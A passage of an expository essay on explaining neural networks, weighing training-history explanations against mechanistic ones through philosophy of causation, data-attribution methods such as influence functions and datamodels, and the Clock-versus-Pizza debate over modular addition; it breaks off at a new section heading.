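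But Lewis's condition is very easy to meet. The causal history of the crash includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother, and the causal history of the adding network includes the power station that supplied the electricity. Lewis grants that explanatory information varies in worth. His thesis therefore refutes the claim that history explains nothing, but it gives no reason to think any particular piece of history explains much. Woodward's test is better at separating relevant history from irrelevant history. Electricity from another power station would have produced the same network, so the choice of power station is irrelevant, whereas removing the weight decay would have produced a different network.

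### Triggers and structures

Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, divided causes into two kinds. A triggering cause is one that its effect regularly follows. A structuring cause makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes. Dretske wanted to show how facts about what a brain state represents could help cause behaviour even though biological events trigger it.

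The distinction seems to fit neural networks well. The inputs 100 and 50 trigger the output 37, and training is the reason they trigger 37 and not some other number. The distinction also helps explain why the redundancy argument is so tempting. The argument holds the structure fixed, so only the trigger can make a difference. If we instead hold the input fixed and ask what would have produced a different output, training becomes relevant.

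However, people who prefer mechanistic explanations can argue that the weights are the structuring cause. Dretske defines structuring causes as events, which fits training, but the hardware and programming in his example are standing conditions, as the weights are. Both training and the weights qualify, because training produced the weights that make the inputs lead to 37.

*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a common criticism of Dretske's account, which is that it explains why one type of mental state causes one type of movement, but not what role the state's meaning plays on a particular occasion. A similar complaint applies to training. Weight decay may explain why the network gives correct sums in general, but if 100 and 50 were not in the training set, no step of training dealt with that pair. The best reply cites both the structure that training produced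 and the input that triggered the answer. Training produced a network that adds modulo 113, someone gave it 100 and 50, and so it answered 37. This explains the particular answer, though it leaves out every step of the computation.

### Lucie's two questions

The two accounts may answer different questions, in which case they don't conflict. An example in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) supports this. A bank turns Lucie down for a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She wants to know why that number measures creditworthiness, and why she got 550.

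The bank answers the first question with history. Its programmers took millions of old cases that human assessors had scored and repeatedly adjusted the network to bring its scores closer to the assessors'. With other training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's politics or their favourite films. Cappelen and Dever argue more generally that what an AI system's outputs are about depends on things outside the system. On such a view, if a copy of SmartCredit that arose by chance output 550, that output might not be about Lucie's credit.

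None of this seems to answer the second question, and neither do the weights. The bank shows Lucie the roughly 100,000 numbers that represent her and lets her watch a network with about 150,000 connections turn them into 550, but she understands no more than she did before.

History can explain a single decision as well as what a network is for, but the bank's history was too general to do so. Suppose the assessors had given people with records like Lucie's about 550, and SmartCredit would have given her about 650 if the assessors had given those people 650. Then the assessors' scores explain why she got 550 rather than 650. Lucie might find this more useful than a description of the mechanism, because she learns whose judgement to dispute.

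The two accounts can also conflict. Someone might say that SmartCredit marks people down for late payments because the assessors did. If examining the network showed that it ignores late payments, this explanation would be wrong, because there would be no such behavior to explain. Mechanistic research can therefore refute a historical explanation, even though the two usually answer different questions.

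### Whether history is only evidence

Another way to defend the redundancy argument is to accept that history is useful, but only as a clue. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but doesn't explain the storm. Similarly, a run's use of weight decay might only be evidence that the network contains a general method, and we no longer need that evidence once we have found the method in the weights.

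Training history is sometimes evidence that a model is reliable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss people who treat a model as an oracle that gives predictions without reasons. These people can still have grounds to believe a prediction, such as the model's past accuracy or some knowledge of its training, but those grounds have nothing to do with the prediction's content.

We can test whether something caused a network's behaviour or is only a clue to it by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Removing regularisation stopped the adding networks from generalising beyond their training pairs, and suppressing syntactic attention during BERT's training weakened its grammar, so both features of training were causes. Editing a saved graph of the loss wouldn't change the network, so the graph is only a clue, though it may be good evidence of what happened. A cause can also be a clue,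 as when a doctor infers lung damage from a patient's years of smoking.

### Sober's classroom

Biologists and philosophers have had a similar dispute about natural selection. In a 1984 book, *The Nature of Selection*, Sober imagined a classroom in which every pupil can read at third-grade level. Perhaps a teacher taught each of them, or perhaps the school admits only children who can already read that well. The admission test would explain why the room is full of readers, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, can read, because Sam would be able to read even without the test.

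Sober argued that natural selection is like the admission test. Selection explains why a population consists mostly of animals with a certain trait, while inheritance and development explain why any one animal has it. The precise claim, as stated in *What selection can and cannot explain* (Helgeson, 2013), is that selection can't explain why an individual has its traits instead of being the same individual with different ones.

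Karen Neander replied that this treats natural selection as a sieve, when it is cumulative. Selection preserves early versions of a complex trait, which later generations can build on. Without selection, the finished trait would probably never have arisen, so selection seems to be part of why individuals have it.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, sets out Sober's argument using a population in which each organism has a single parent and selection favours trait G over trait B. One organism has inherited G. If selection had favoured B instead, its parent would either have had no offspring or have had the same offspring with the same traits. Either way, that organism would not have had B, so Sober concludes that selection doesn't explain why it has G rather than B. The argument assumes that an organism could not have had a different parent, a view known as origin essentialism.

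Birch accepts that assumption for the sake of argument but rejects the test of relevance, under which a cause explains a contrast only if reversing it would have produced the alternative. Suppose a traveller can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Fixing only one of these problems would not have got the traveller to Paris, so by this test neither explains why the traveller is stuck, though obviously both do. The test can also imply that the genes a dark moth inherited from its parents don't explain why it is dark. If selection against pale moths were strong enough, pale parents would have died before breeding, so changing the parents' genes would have prevented the moth from being born rather than made it pale.

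*Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* (Witteveen 2019) defends Sober's side. If a woman called Rose always chooses blue-eyed partners, her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why her current partner, Thom, does, since his eyes were blue before she met him. Witteveen thinks that critics such as Birch misunderstand contrastive questions. When we ask why an animal has one trait rather than another, we assume that it exists and has one of the two, so a cause that only determines whether the animal is born doesn't answer the question. This account of Sober's question is fair, but it also shows that the question is narrow.

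### Teaching a network and choosing one

Gradient descent changes a network as a teacher changes a pupil. Suppose a network has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and the loss is (w − 1)². With a step size of 0.25, each update moves w halfway to 1, so w is 0.875 after three steps. If the loss had been (w + 1)², the same weight would have reached −0.875. The example meets even Sober's strict test, because the same network, with the same starting weight, would have turned out differently with a different loss.

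Developers also choose between networks. Suppose they do ten runs, each with a 20% chance of producing a network that passes a certain test, and then release one that passes if there is one. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so choosing raises the chance that the released network passes from 20% to about 89%, without changing any network's weights. If the released network came from the seventh run, the developers' choice explains why the company's product passes the test, but not why that network does, since it would have passed even if they hadn't released it.

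Someone who sees only the released network may mistake the effect of choosing among trained networks for the effect of training. They may conclude that the training procedure reliably produces networks that pass, when four out of five fail. To explain a released network by its training, we also need to know how many runs its developers discarded.

In gradient descent, one network persists from step to step, which is what matters for Sober's argument. This is so even though some people regard gradient descent as a kind of natural selection, because each step in effect beats all the other small steps the optimiser could have taken. Even a program that made random changes to one network and kept only those that lowered the loss would explain the network's traits much as teaching explains a pupil's. Witteveen similarly allows that selection can be part of a developmental explanation of an animal's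 traits, if it affects the surroundings in which the animal grows up and those surroundings affect its traits.

Networks also avoid a problem that Birch raises for Sober. We could know everything about how a chameleon grows its long, sticky tongue and still wonder why the tongue is so good for catching insects. If only selection can explain that, and selection can't explain an individual's traits, nothing explains why this chameleon is so well adapted. In gradient descent, however, the process that builds a network also uses the loss to measure the network's performance. A single account can therefore explain both how the network came to have its rotations and why they suit the task.

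In the case closest to Neander's, developers repeatedly copy their best network, train the copies further and choose the best one again. Suppose an ability requires three improvements in order, and each copy has a 10% chance of acquiring the next one in a round of training. A single network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of acquiring all three in three rounds. If the developers make 100 copies each round and continue from one that has improved, they will almost certainly succeed in three rounds, because the chance that all 100 copies fail in a given round is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 30,000.

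The choices explain why the developers ended up with some network that has the ability. They also explain why this particular network has the first improvement, if the same network could have started from a different copy. If a different starting copy would have made it a different network, Sober's answer still holds. For animals this raises a difficult question about identity, but for computer files we can decide what counts as the same network, as long as we state our decision.

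### What each side must concede

Those who favour explaining a network by its finished weights can't conclude that training doesn't explain an output just because the weights fix it. They must also accept that no one can tell from the weights whether a model is repeating its training data. Those who favour history have to accept that a mechanistic explanation of an output can be complete without mentioning training, and that a training event explains present behaviour only if it left a trace in the weights. Even then, being part of the causal history isn't enough to make an event a good explanation.

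Some of the remaining disagreement is only about which question to answer. For example, one person may explain why a company's product passes a test, while another explains why the network from its seventh run passes. But whether Lucie would have scored 650 if the assessors had judged similar people more kindly is a question of fact, which neither side can settle by choosing a different question.

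## What would have happened under different training

To find out whether kinder assessors would have raised Lucie's score, the bank could raise the scores the assessors gave to people like her, retrain SmartCredit and check her new score. But it would first have to decide what to keep the same, and the answer can depend on that decision.

### What changes and what stays the same

We can write a training run as

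θ = A(D, s)

where θ is the finished network's weights, D is the training data and s is the seed. A is the procedure, meaning everything else about the run, such as the architecture, the loss, the optimiser and the number of steps. If the computer does its arithmetic the same way each time, A, D and s together determine θ. Let m(θ) be whatever we want to explain, such as the score the network gives Lucie. A training counterfactual is a claim about what m(θ) would have been with a different A, D or s.

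Suppose we want to know the effect of some part of the data, z. A single-run claim compares the actual network with the one that the same seed would have produced without z:

single-run effect = m(A(D, s)) − m(A(D without z, s))

An average claim compares what such runs produce with and without z, where E means the average over seeds:

average effect = E[m(A(D, s))] − E[m(A(D without z, s))]

A changed-objective claim is about what would have happened if the data had stayed the same but A had been replaced with A′, a procedure with a different loss. It can be about one seed or an average over many. Chen and colleagues tested such a claim by penalising syntactic attention in BERT. Comparing the two networks requires a shared test, such as BLiMP, because the losses of the two procedures measure different things.

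Training without an example z can mean several things. The seed fixes the order in which a run uses its examples, so deleting z may push all the later ones into different batches. The network might then change for reasons unrelated to z's content. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this by leaving every example in its place and multiplying the loss on the removed ones by zero. Other researchers let the batches change but keep the number of training steps the same, or fill the gap with more of the remaining data.

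### One run and the average run

Suppose seven out of ten seeds produce networks that learn a certain rule, but only four of the same ten do when a particular set of examples is left out of training. On average, the examples raise the chance of learning the rule from 40% to 70%.

We can't infer from this what the examples did in any particular run. If the four seeds that learn the rule without the examples are among the seven that learn it with them, the examples made a difference to three of the ten seeds. But the overlap could be as small as one seed, in which case the examples caused six networks to learn the rule and prevented three from learning it. So the chance that a randomly chosen one of the seven networks needed the examples to learn the rule is between 3/7 and 6/7.

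To find out what would have happened to one network without the examples, we have to rerun its own seed without them. Running other seeds only helps us estimate the average effect, and even an average of zero wouldn't settle the question for this network, because the examples might help some seeds and harm just as many others. We still need more seeds to estimate the average, since ten runs are not many. If the examples made no difference and the eleven successes were spread at random over the twenty runs, the runs with the examples would get seven or more of them about 18% of the time.

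A single-run claim can also be true without explaining much. Some training procedures are so sensitive that almost any change to the data alters the result. Suppose removing any one example would have made a network lose the rule. Then it's true that the network would have lost the rule without example 512, but it would be misleading to single out that example as the reason it has the rule. Ilyas and Engstrom call a procedure smooth if, roughly, doubling a small change in an example's importance doubles the change in the output. They say many standard procedures aren't smooth, although researchers can often find a similar procedure that is.

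### Claims that name only the outcome

People who explain a network by what it could have learned instead often say something like "if it had learned the other solution, it would have got this wrong". Unlike the claims above, this one specifies an outcome of training but no change to A, D or s that would lead to it.

If the adding network had learned a lookup table, it would have failed on new pairs. This claim follows from what a lookup table is, so no training experiment could refute it. But it doesn't specify how the network would have acquired the table. We could produce a network with a lookup table by stopping the run at about the 1,400th pass, or by removing the regularisation. If training continued unchanged in each case, the first network would develop rotations, but the second apparently never would. So we can't say what "the network with the lookup table" would have done next until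 we specify which network we mean.

To make such a claim testable, we have to specify what change in training is supposed to produce the other solution and what stays the same. We also need a way to recognise the other solution without relying on the behaviour we are trying to explain. Otherwise, any network that fails on new pairs will count as having a lookup table. Finally, we have to say whether the claim is about this seed or a proportion of seeds. "Without regularisation, most seeds would have led to a network that stores its answers and fails on new pairs" meets these conditions if we can identify stored answers by examining the weights. Unlike the original claim, it also states a cause to which we can apply Woodward's test.

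Someone could also set a network's weights by hand to implement a lookup table. This would show how a network with that solution behaves, but not whether any training run would have produced it.

### Retraining many times

The most direct way to test a training counterfactual is to change the training and run it again. This usually takes too much computation for large models, and even for small ones the time adds up. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Training a network on half of them took 17 seconds. At that speed, retraining without each photograph in turn would take one processor about ten days, and doing so with 100 random seeds per photograph would take more than two and a half years.

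They found a cheaper way to get average effects. They picked a random half of the training photographs, trained a network on it, and recorded how the network did on a particular test photograph. Their measure was the margin, the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for any wrong class, so a network with a positive margin gets the photograph right. After doing this with 300,000 random halves, they fitted a simple formula, which they call a datamodel:

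predicted margin = constant + total weight of the training photographs in the half

Each test photograph needs its own datamodel, but the same 300,000 networks can be used to fit all of them. A datamodel gives each training photograph a weight. The fitting method pushes most of these weights to zero, since the answer for one test photograph probably doesn't depend on all 50,000 training photographs. Adding up the weights of a group of training photographs predicts the effect of removing them.

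For new random halves, the predictions correlated almost perfectly (above 0.99) with the average margin of 100 networks. Removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs from the full collection, such as those most similar to the test photograph, was a harder test because the datamodels had been fitted only to random halves. Predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.96, and of 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

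Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to look for the smallest group of training photographs whose removal would make networks get a test photograph wrong on average. For about half of the 300 test photographs they tried, removing 250 training photographs or fewer was enough, and for a fifth it took fewer than 40. They checked these groups by retraining several networks without them, and in over 90% of cases the networks usually made the mistake. This is a fairly precise explanation of why networks get a photograph right, but they stress that datamodels describe the networks a training procedure tends to produce, not any specific network.

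Adding up weights can also mislead when training examples are redundant. Suppose a network classifies a photograph correctly, scoring 1, if its training data include at least one of two near-identical pictures, and otherwise scores 0. A network trained on a random half of the data always scores 1 if that half contains the first picture. If it doesn't, the network scores 1 only when the half contains the second picture, which happens about half the time. The datamodel therefore gives each picture a weight of 0.5. It correctly predicts that removing both pictures will lower the score by 1, but it also predicts that removing just one will lower the score by 0.5, when the score would not change.

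### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, avoid retraining altogether. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they estimate what would happen if we changed one example's importance by a tiny amount. To estimate the effect of removing the example, one assumes that the effect keeps growing at the same rate:

θ without z ≈ θ + (1/N) × H⁻¹ × g

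N is the number of examples, and g is the slope of the loss on z at the finished weights. H is the curvature of the average loss, or how fast its slope changes as the weights change. If there is only one weight, H is a single number and H⁻¹ is 1/H. The formula makes sense because the pull of z exactly balances the pull of all the other examples at the finished weights. Without z, the weights move in the direction the other examples pull them, and they move further if the average loss is less curved.

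We can check this with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Suppose a "network" has one weight, θ, which it always outputs, and the loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. Without 10, the mean is 2, so the true effect of removing 10 is to lower θ by 2.

For the estimate, N is 4 and the curvature is 1. The slope of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula gives 4 + (1/4) × (−6) = 2.5, so it predicts a fall of only 1.5.

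The estimate falls short because the formula assumes θ keeps changing at its initial rate, when the rate actually increases as the 10 is removed. If we halve the importance of the 10, the best value of θ is 5.5/1.75, or about 3.14, so the first half of the removal lowers it by 0.86. The second half lowers it by 1.14, because the total importance of the data is smaller by then and the same reduction has a larger effect.

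When we remove one number from a set of N, the mean changes by the distance between that number and the original mean, divided by N − 1. The estimate divides by N instead, so it is a quarter too small with four numbers but only 0.1% too small with a thousand. This error hardly matters when we remove one example from a large collection, but it matters more if we remove a large part of the data.

### What influence functions measure in deep networks

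H is difficult to calculate for a network because it has a row and a column for every weight. Even for the adding network, which has about 200,000 weights, H would contain about 40 billion numbers, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reaches it. The loss of a deep network usually has many low points, and training often stops before reaching any of them.

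The estimates often differed substantially from the results of actual retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) found that, for most networks, little of this mismatch came from approximating H or from assuming a constant rate. Those errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences. Most of the mismatch arose because people took the formula to estimate the effect of retraining, when it estimates a different quantity.

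The formula describes a small move away from the finished weights, but retraining starts from the original random weights and can end at a different low point of the loss. Researchers usually add a number to the diagonal of H to make the calculation possible, which has the same effect as penalising large changes to the weights. If the original run stopped early, retraining that continues from the finished weights also includes the effect of training for longer.

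Bae and colleagues therefore defined another comparison, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the finished network and adjusts the weights to do worse on the removed example, while keeping both the weights and the predictions on the training data close to what they were. The researchers trained several networks on handwritten digits, removed 20 examples one at a time, and measured how the loss on test images changed. The table shows how strongly the influence estimates correlated with each kind of result.

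| Network | Retraining from the original weights | Further training from the finished weights | Staying close to the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, many of the correlations in the first two columns could be due to chance. The last column is clearly better, though the agreement is weaker if we compare only how the examples rank (for LeNet, the rank correlation is 0.52).

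Bae and colleagues conclude that, in a deep network, influence functions accurately estimate how the finished network would shift if we nudged it to do worse on an example, and that these estimates are good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. They are less helpful for explaining a network by its history, because that shift may not be what would have happened if the network had never seen the example. The formula also uses the training data and the finished weights but nothing about how the run reached those weights, so two runs with different histories and the same final weights would get exactly the same estimates.

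### Noise between runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, arguing that much of the poor match with retraining is noise. Removing one example from a large collection has a tiny effect, which can easily be hidden by the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. The correlation was close to zero when they compared predictions with individual retrained networks, but approached 90% when they compared averages over hundreds of seeds. This may explain some of the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found.

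This test used unrolled differentiation, a relative of influence functions that takes more computation. It follows a training run step by step and tracks how the weights would differ if one example had counted slightly less. For example, with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, a run could start at 0 and cover half the remaining distance to 4 at each step. The sensitivity to the 10 is −5 after one step and −6.75 after three. With more steps it settles at −6, the value we used in the influence formula. Removing the 10 from a run that stops after three steps therefore has a different effect than the formula predicts.

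Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, unrolled differentiation also approaches the influence function in deep networks as training continues, except for changes along directions where the loss is flat. Those changes can depend on the history of the run. In the concrete network, they barely affected the predictions, and the two methods had a correlation of about 90%.

They also argue that it is worth predicting more than the average. Suppose that half the runs output 4 and half output 6 when the data include a certain example, but without it, half output 0 and half output 10. The average is 5 either way, so the average effect is zero, but the example makes the result of training much more predictable. One can measure this by the change in variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outputs would have to move to turn one set of results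 into the other (4 in this case).

To see how often this matters, they trained 50 networks with a random tenth of the data removed, and repeated this for 20 different tenths. They then ranked the tenths by their effect on the average and, separately, on the variance. A tenth in the top two of one ranking was also in the top two of the other only 8% of the time for the concrete network and 11% of the time for a network that read handwritten digits. Unrelated rankings would agree about 10% of the time. So knowing how a tenth affected the average was almost no help in predicting how it affected the variance. Of the methods they tried, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well. All of these networks were small, however.

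### Predicting a single run

None of this predicts what one particular run would have produced. Suppose that with the same data, half the seeds give an output of 3 and half give 5. The best prediction from the data alone is 4, which is wrong by 1 every time. Ilyas and Engstrom remove this error by fixing the seed, so that only the data varies. Their method, MAGIC, works backwards through every step of the actual run to calculate exactly how the final output changes when the weight given to each example changes slightly. It then assumes, as influence functions do, that larger changes in weight have proportionally larger effects.

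They tested it by removing random sets of training examples, retraining with the same seed, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the examples removed, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. They did the same with Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, which they trained further on examples of instructions and answers. The correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. Removing more of the data, up to 20%, made the predictions worse, as one would expect from a method that assumes a constant rate.

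These results are impressive for single-run claims. But the test with Gemma covered only the last stage of the model's training, so it doesn't show what the model would have been like if its original training text had been different. Fine-tuning experiments on misaligned behaviour have the same limit. The tests also removed examples at random, so they don't show that the method would correctly predict the effect of removing the examples it ranks as most important, which is usually what we want to know when we ask which data explain a behaviour.

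Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the network, and each further output takes the same amount again. The training procedure also has to be smooth. One way to achieve this is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC can't measure the effect of anything the network learned in those steps.

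A perfect method for single runs would also give average effects, since we could apply it to many seeds and average the results. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that the reverse is not true. In the ten-seed example, we could know the 70% and the 40% exactly and still not know whether any given network needed the data.

### Checking attribution in language models

Researchers have used influence functions on language models with as many as 52 billion weights. Hardly anyone can check the estimates by retraining a model that large. Another test is to prompt the model for a fact and see whether the method ranks passages that state the fact above other training text. But a passage can state a fact without being the reason the model outputs it, for instance if a hundred other passages also state it.

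More recent work tries to tie attribution to actual changes in training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the training procedure fixed and changes one property of the text at a time. This comparison suits claims about average effects, because any difference between the resulting models must come from that property or from the seed. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution should be judged by whether it improves pretraining decisions. It adds that the examples that influenced a model most need not be the best ones to show it next, and that attribution's distinctive contribution is to explain why some data help.

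### Removing a construction from the training text

If a model is small enough, researchers can remove a chosen kind of sentence from its training data and retrain it from scratch. Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". English speakers accept these phrases even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. A language model might accept them because such phrases appeared in its training data, or because it generalized from more common phrases.

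Their training text had about 100 million words, a realistic amount for a person to encounter. They found the construction in 2,448 sentences, about 0.02% of the total. They tested each model on 2,027 phrases it had not seen, each with four ungrammatical variants, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The model got an item right only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four variants, so random choices would succeed 6.25% of the time ((1/2)⁴ = 1/16). The scoring corrected for word frequency because removing sentences changes how often particular words appear.

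Models trained on the full text got about 70% of the items right. Models trained without the 2,448 sentences averaged 47%, which is still far better than chance.

The search for the construction might have missed some examples, which the models could have learned from. To test this, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the sentences they had found with versions in an ungrammatical order, imitating a search that had missed 300. The models' scores hardly changed. In another experiment, they replaced all 2,448 with versions in the order "five beautiful a days". Models that saw this made-up construction got only 37% right when tested on it, a lower score than models got on the real construction without seeing any examples of it.

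Other sentences in the text must have been helping. Misra and Mahowald therefore removed the construction along with other kinds of sentence, each time adding more of the remaining text to keep the total the same. The models rated the construction as clearly less likely when the removed text treated a plural amount as a single thing, as in "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". Removing enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" also made the construction clearly less likely. Removing phrases such as "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, although they look more like the construction than "a few days" does. A researcher who looked for the responsible sentences by resemblance would probably have chosen the wrong ones.

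A control experiment removed the same amount of text at random, about 570,000 sentences, but kept these related phrases. Models trained on this text rated the construction higher than models trained without the phrases. The lower ratings were therefore not simply the result of training on less varied text.

When the models could learn from the construction itself, removing the related phrases had much less effect. Each source can partly substitute for the other, like the two near-identical pictures, so removing only one understates its importance. The results are also averages over three seeds, so they explain why models trained on this text tend to accept "a beautiful five days", but one of the three models might have accepted it just as readily without the related phrases.

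## Whether the alternative solutions were real

People often explain why a network learned one solution by saying that training made another less likely. This explanation can be right only if the network could have learned the other solution. Sceptics suspect that the network could not have learned many of the alternatives in such explanations, and that people invent them once they know the result.

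### Just-so stories about training

One possible explanation for why the adding network adds angles is that its attention heads make multiplication easy. This sounds reasonable, since adding angles involves multiplying cosines and sines, and attention works by multiplying. If it is right, a similar network with weaker attention would have learned to add some other way.

In their 1979 paper *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked a similar habit. They complained that their colleagues divided an animal into traits and thought of a use for each one, then thought of another if the first turned out to be wrong. Critics call such explanations just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales, such as the one about how the leopard got his spots.

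One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds. A researcher put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The residents attacked the dummy most the first time. The researcher concluded that males are most aggressive while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin replied that the birds might have learned that the dummy was harmless. The researcher could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid, but hadn't done so.

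The same objection applies to the claim about attention. If the network had learned to add in some other way, someone could have said that its hidden neurons made that way easy. Training the network again with weaker attention would be the equivalent of showing the bird the dummy later.

Philosophers also distinguish explaining how something could have happened (a how-possibly explanation) from explaining how it did happen (a how-actually explanation). If a dog gets out of a garden, a gap under the fence explains how it could have escaped, but we need evidence such as paw prints in the gap to show that it went that way. Likewise, the fact that attention can multiply explains only how the network could have come to add angles.

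In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford raised a harder problem, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of all the plausible ones. Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to do so. For example, physicists in 1800 accepted Newton's theory of gravity without considering general relativity, because none of them had conceived of it.

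For example, ruling out a lookup table did not establish that the adding network worked by adding angles. A lookup table was the obvious alternative when Nanda and colleagues published their account, but within months other researchers had described a different general method.

### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method of adding angles the Clock. In the alternative, the Pizza, the network also places the numbers around a circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

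On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The point halfway between 9 and 5 is inside the circle, on the line from the centre to 7. For 1 + 1, the halfway point is at 1, directly opposite 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its halfway point on the line from 1 to 7. Pairs that add up to 3 have theirs on a line turned by 15°, and each of the other answers has its own line too. The network only has to find the line nearest the halfway point, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

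Zhong and colleagues show how a network can do this without multiplying the inputs together. Let x be the sum of the two cosines and y the sum of the two sines. Then the direction of the answer is roughly that of the point with these coordinates:

horizontal = (|x| − |y|) / 2

vertical = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / (2√2)

The bars mean we ignore any minus sign, so the two ends of a line give the same result. For 9 and 5, x is −0.87 and y is −0.5. The coordinates come to about 0.18 and 0.35, a point at 63°. The nearest hour is 2, at 60°. Real networks use a more complicated version that still relies on absolute values, which hidden neurons compute easily.

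The Pizza, unlike the Clock, fails when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is opposite 4 and 9 is opposite 3, so both pairs have their halfway point at the centre, although one adds up to 2 and the other to 12. The Pizza's scores are the Clock's scores multiplied by |cos(d/2)|, where d is the angle between the two inputs, so they shrink as the inputs get closer to being opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. In a network that added modulo 59, one circle alone got 32.8% of the pairs right and three got 91.4%.

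That network had constant attention, meaning its heads always gave both inputs the same weight. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each of its three main circles, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A similar network with ordinary attention looked like a Clock, because its scores for correct answers depended much less on the distance between the inputs.

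Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention set at various levels between constant and ordinary. Among networks with circles, the Pizza dominated at low levels and the Clock at high ones, and the change came at a higher level of attention in wider networks. The claim about attention had to be tested by an experiment of this kind, and the results seemed to support it.

However, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved every test pair met the researchers' criterion for having circles. Among networks with two to four layers, no more than 12% did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which were signs of several more unconceived alternatives besides the one Zhong and colleagues had discovered. They left the analysis of these methods for later.

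### When two solutions may be one

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' examples of each and examined all the hidden neurons of one frequency together. If the Clock network had added the angles by this stage, the neurons' activity across the pairs would form a circle. In both networks it formed a filled disc, as one would expect if the network had averaged the points.

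Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared hundreds of newly trained networks. Whether attention was ordinary or constant, the neurons tended to respond most strongly when the two inputs were close together, a pattern Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

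The disc is strong evidence about what the hidden neurons receive, especially because it appeared in the original networks. It doesn't by itself explain why the final scores depended so much less on distance in the network with ordinary attention. The new networks with ordinary and constant attention also differed slightly, but by more than chance would explain. So attention probably affects the computation somewhat, but perhaps not enough to make it a different method.

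If they are right, Nanda and colleagues may have been wrong about how their adding network combines its cosines and sines. Either way, the network uses five frequencies, and removing them damages its performance. The matter isn't settled, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as a Clock.

Whether two networks have the same solution also depends on how much detail we include in the description. A paper from earlier in 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al.), treated the Clock and the Pizza as different circuits that carry out one abstract algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when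 divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency in an adding network narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are the same solution, so neither is an alternative to the other.

Researchers can also make two networks look different by describing them in different terms. Earlier work found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use all the frequencies, while those trained to add use only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which researchers listed the numbers. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying therefore means adding exponents, and the apparent difference in method disappears when we list the numbers by exponent.

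The claim about attention is therefore weaker than it looked in 2023. Attention affects how the scores depend on the inputs, but we can't say it made the network learn the Clock rather than the Pizza until we know that the two are different solutions.

### Networks that disagree about new inputs

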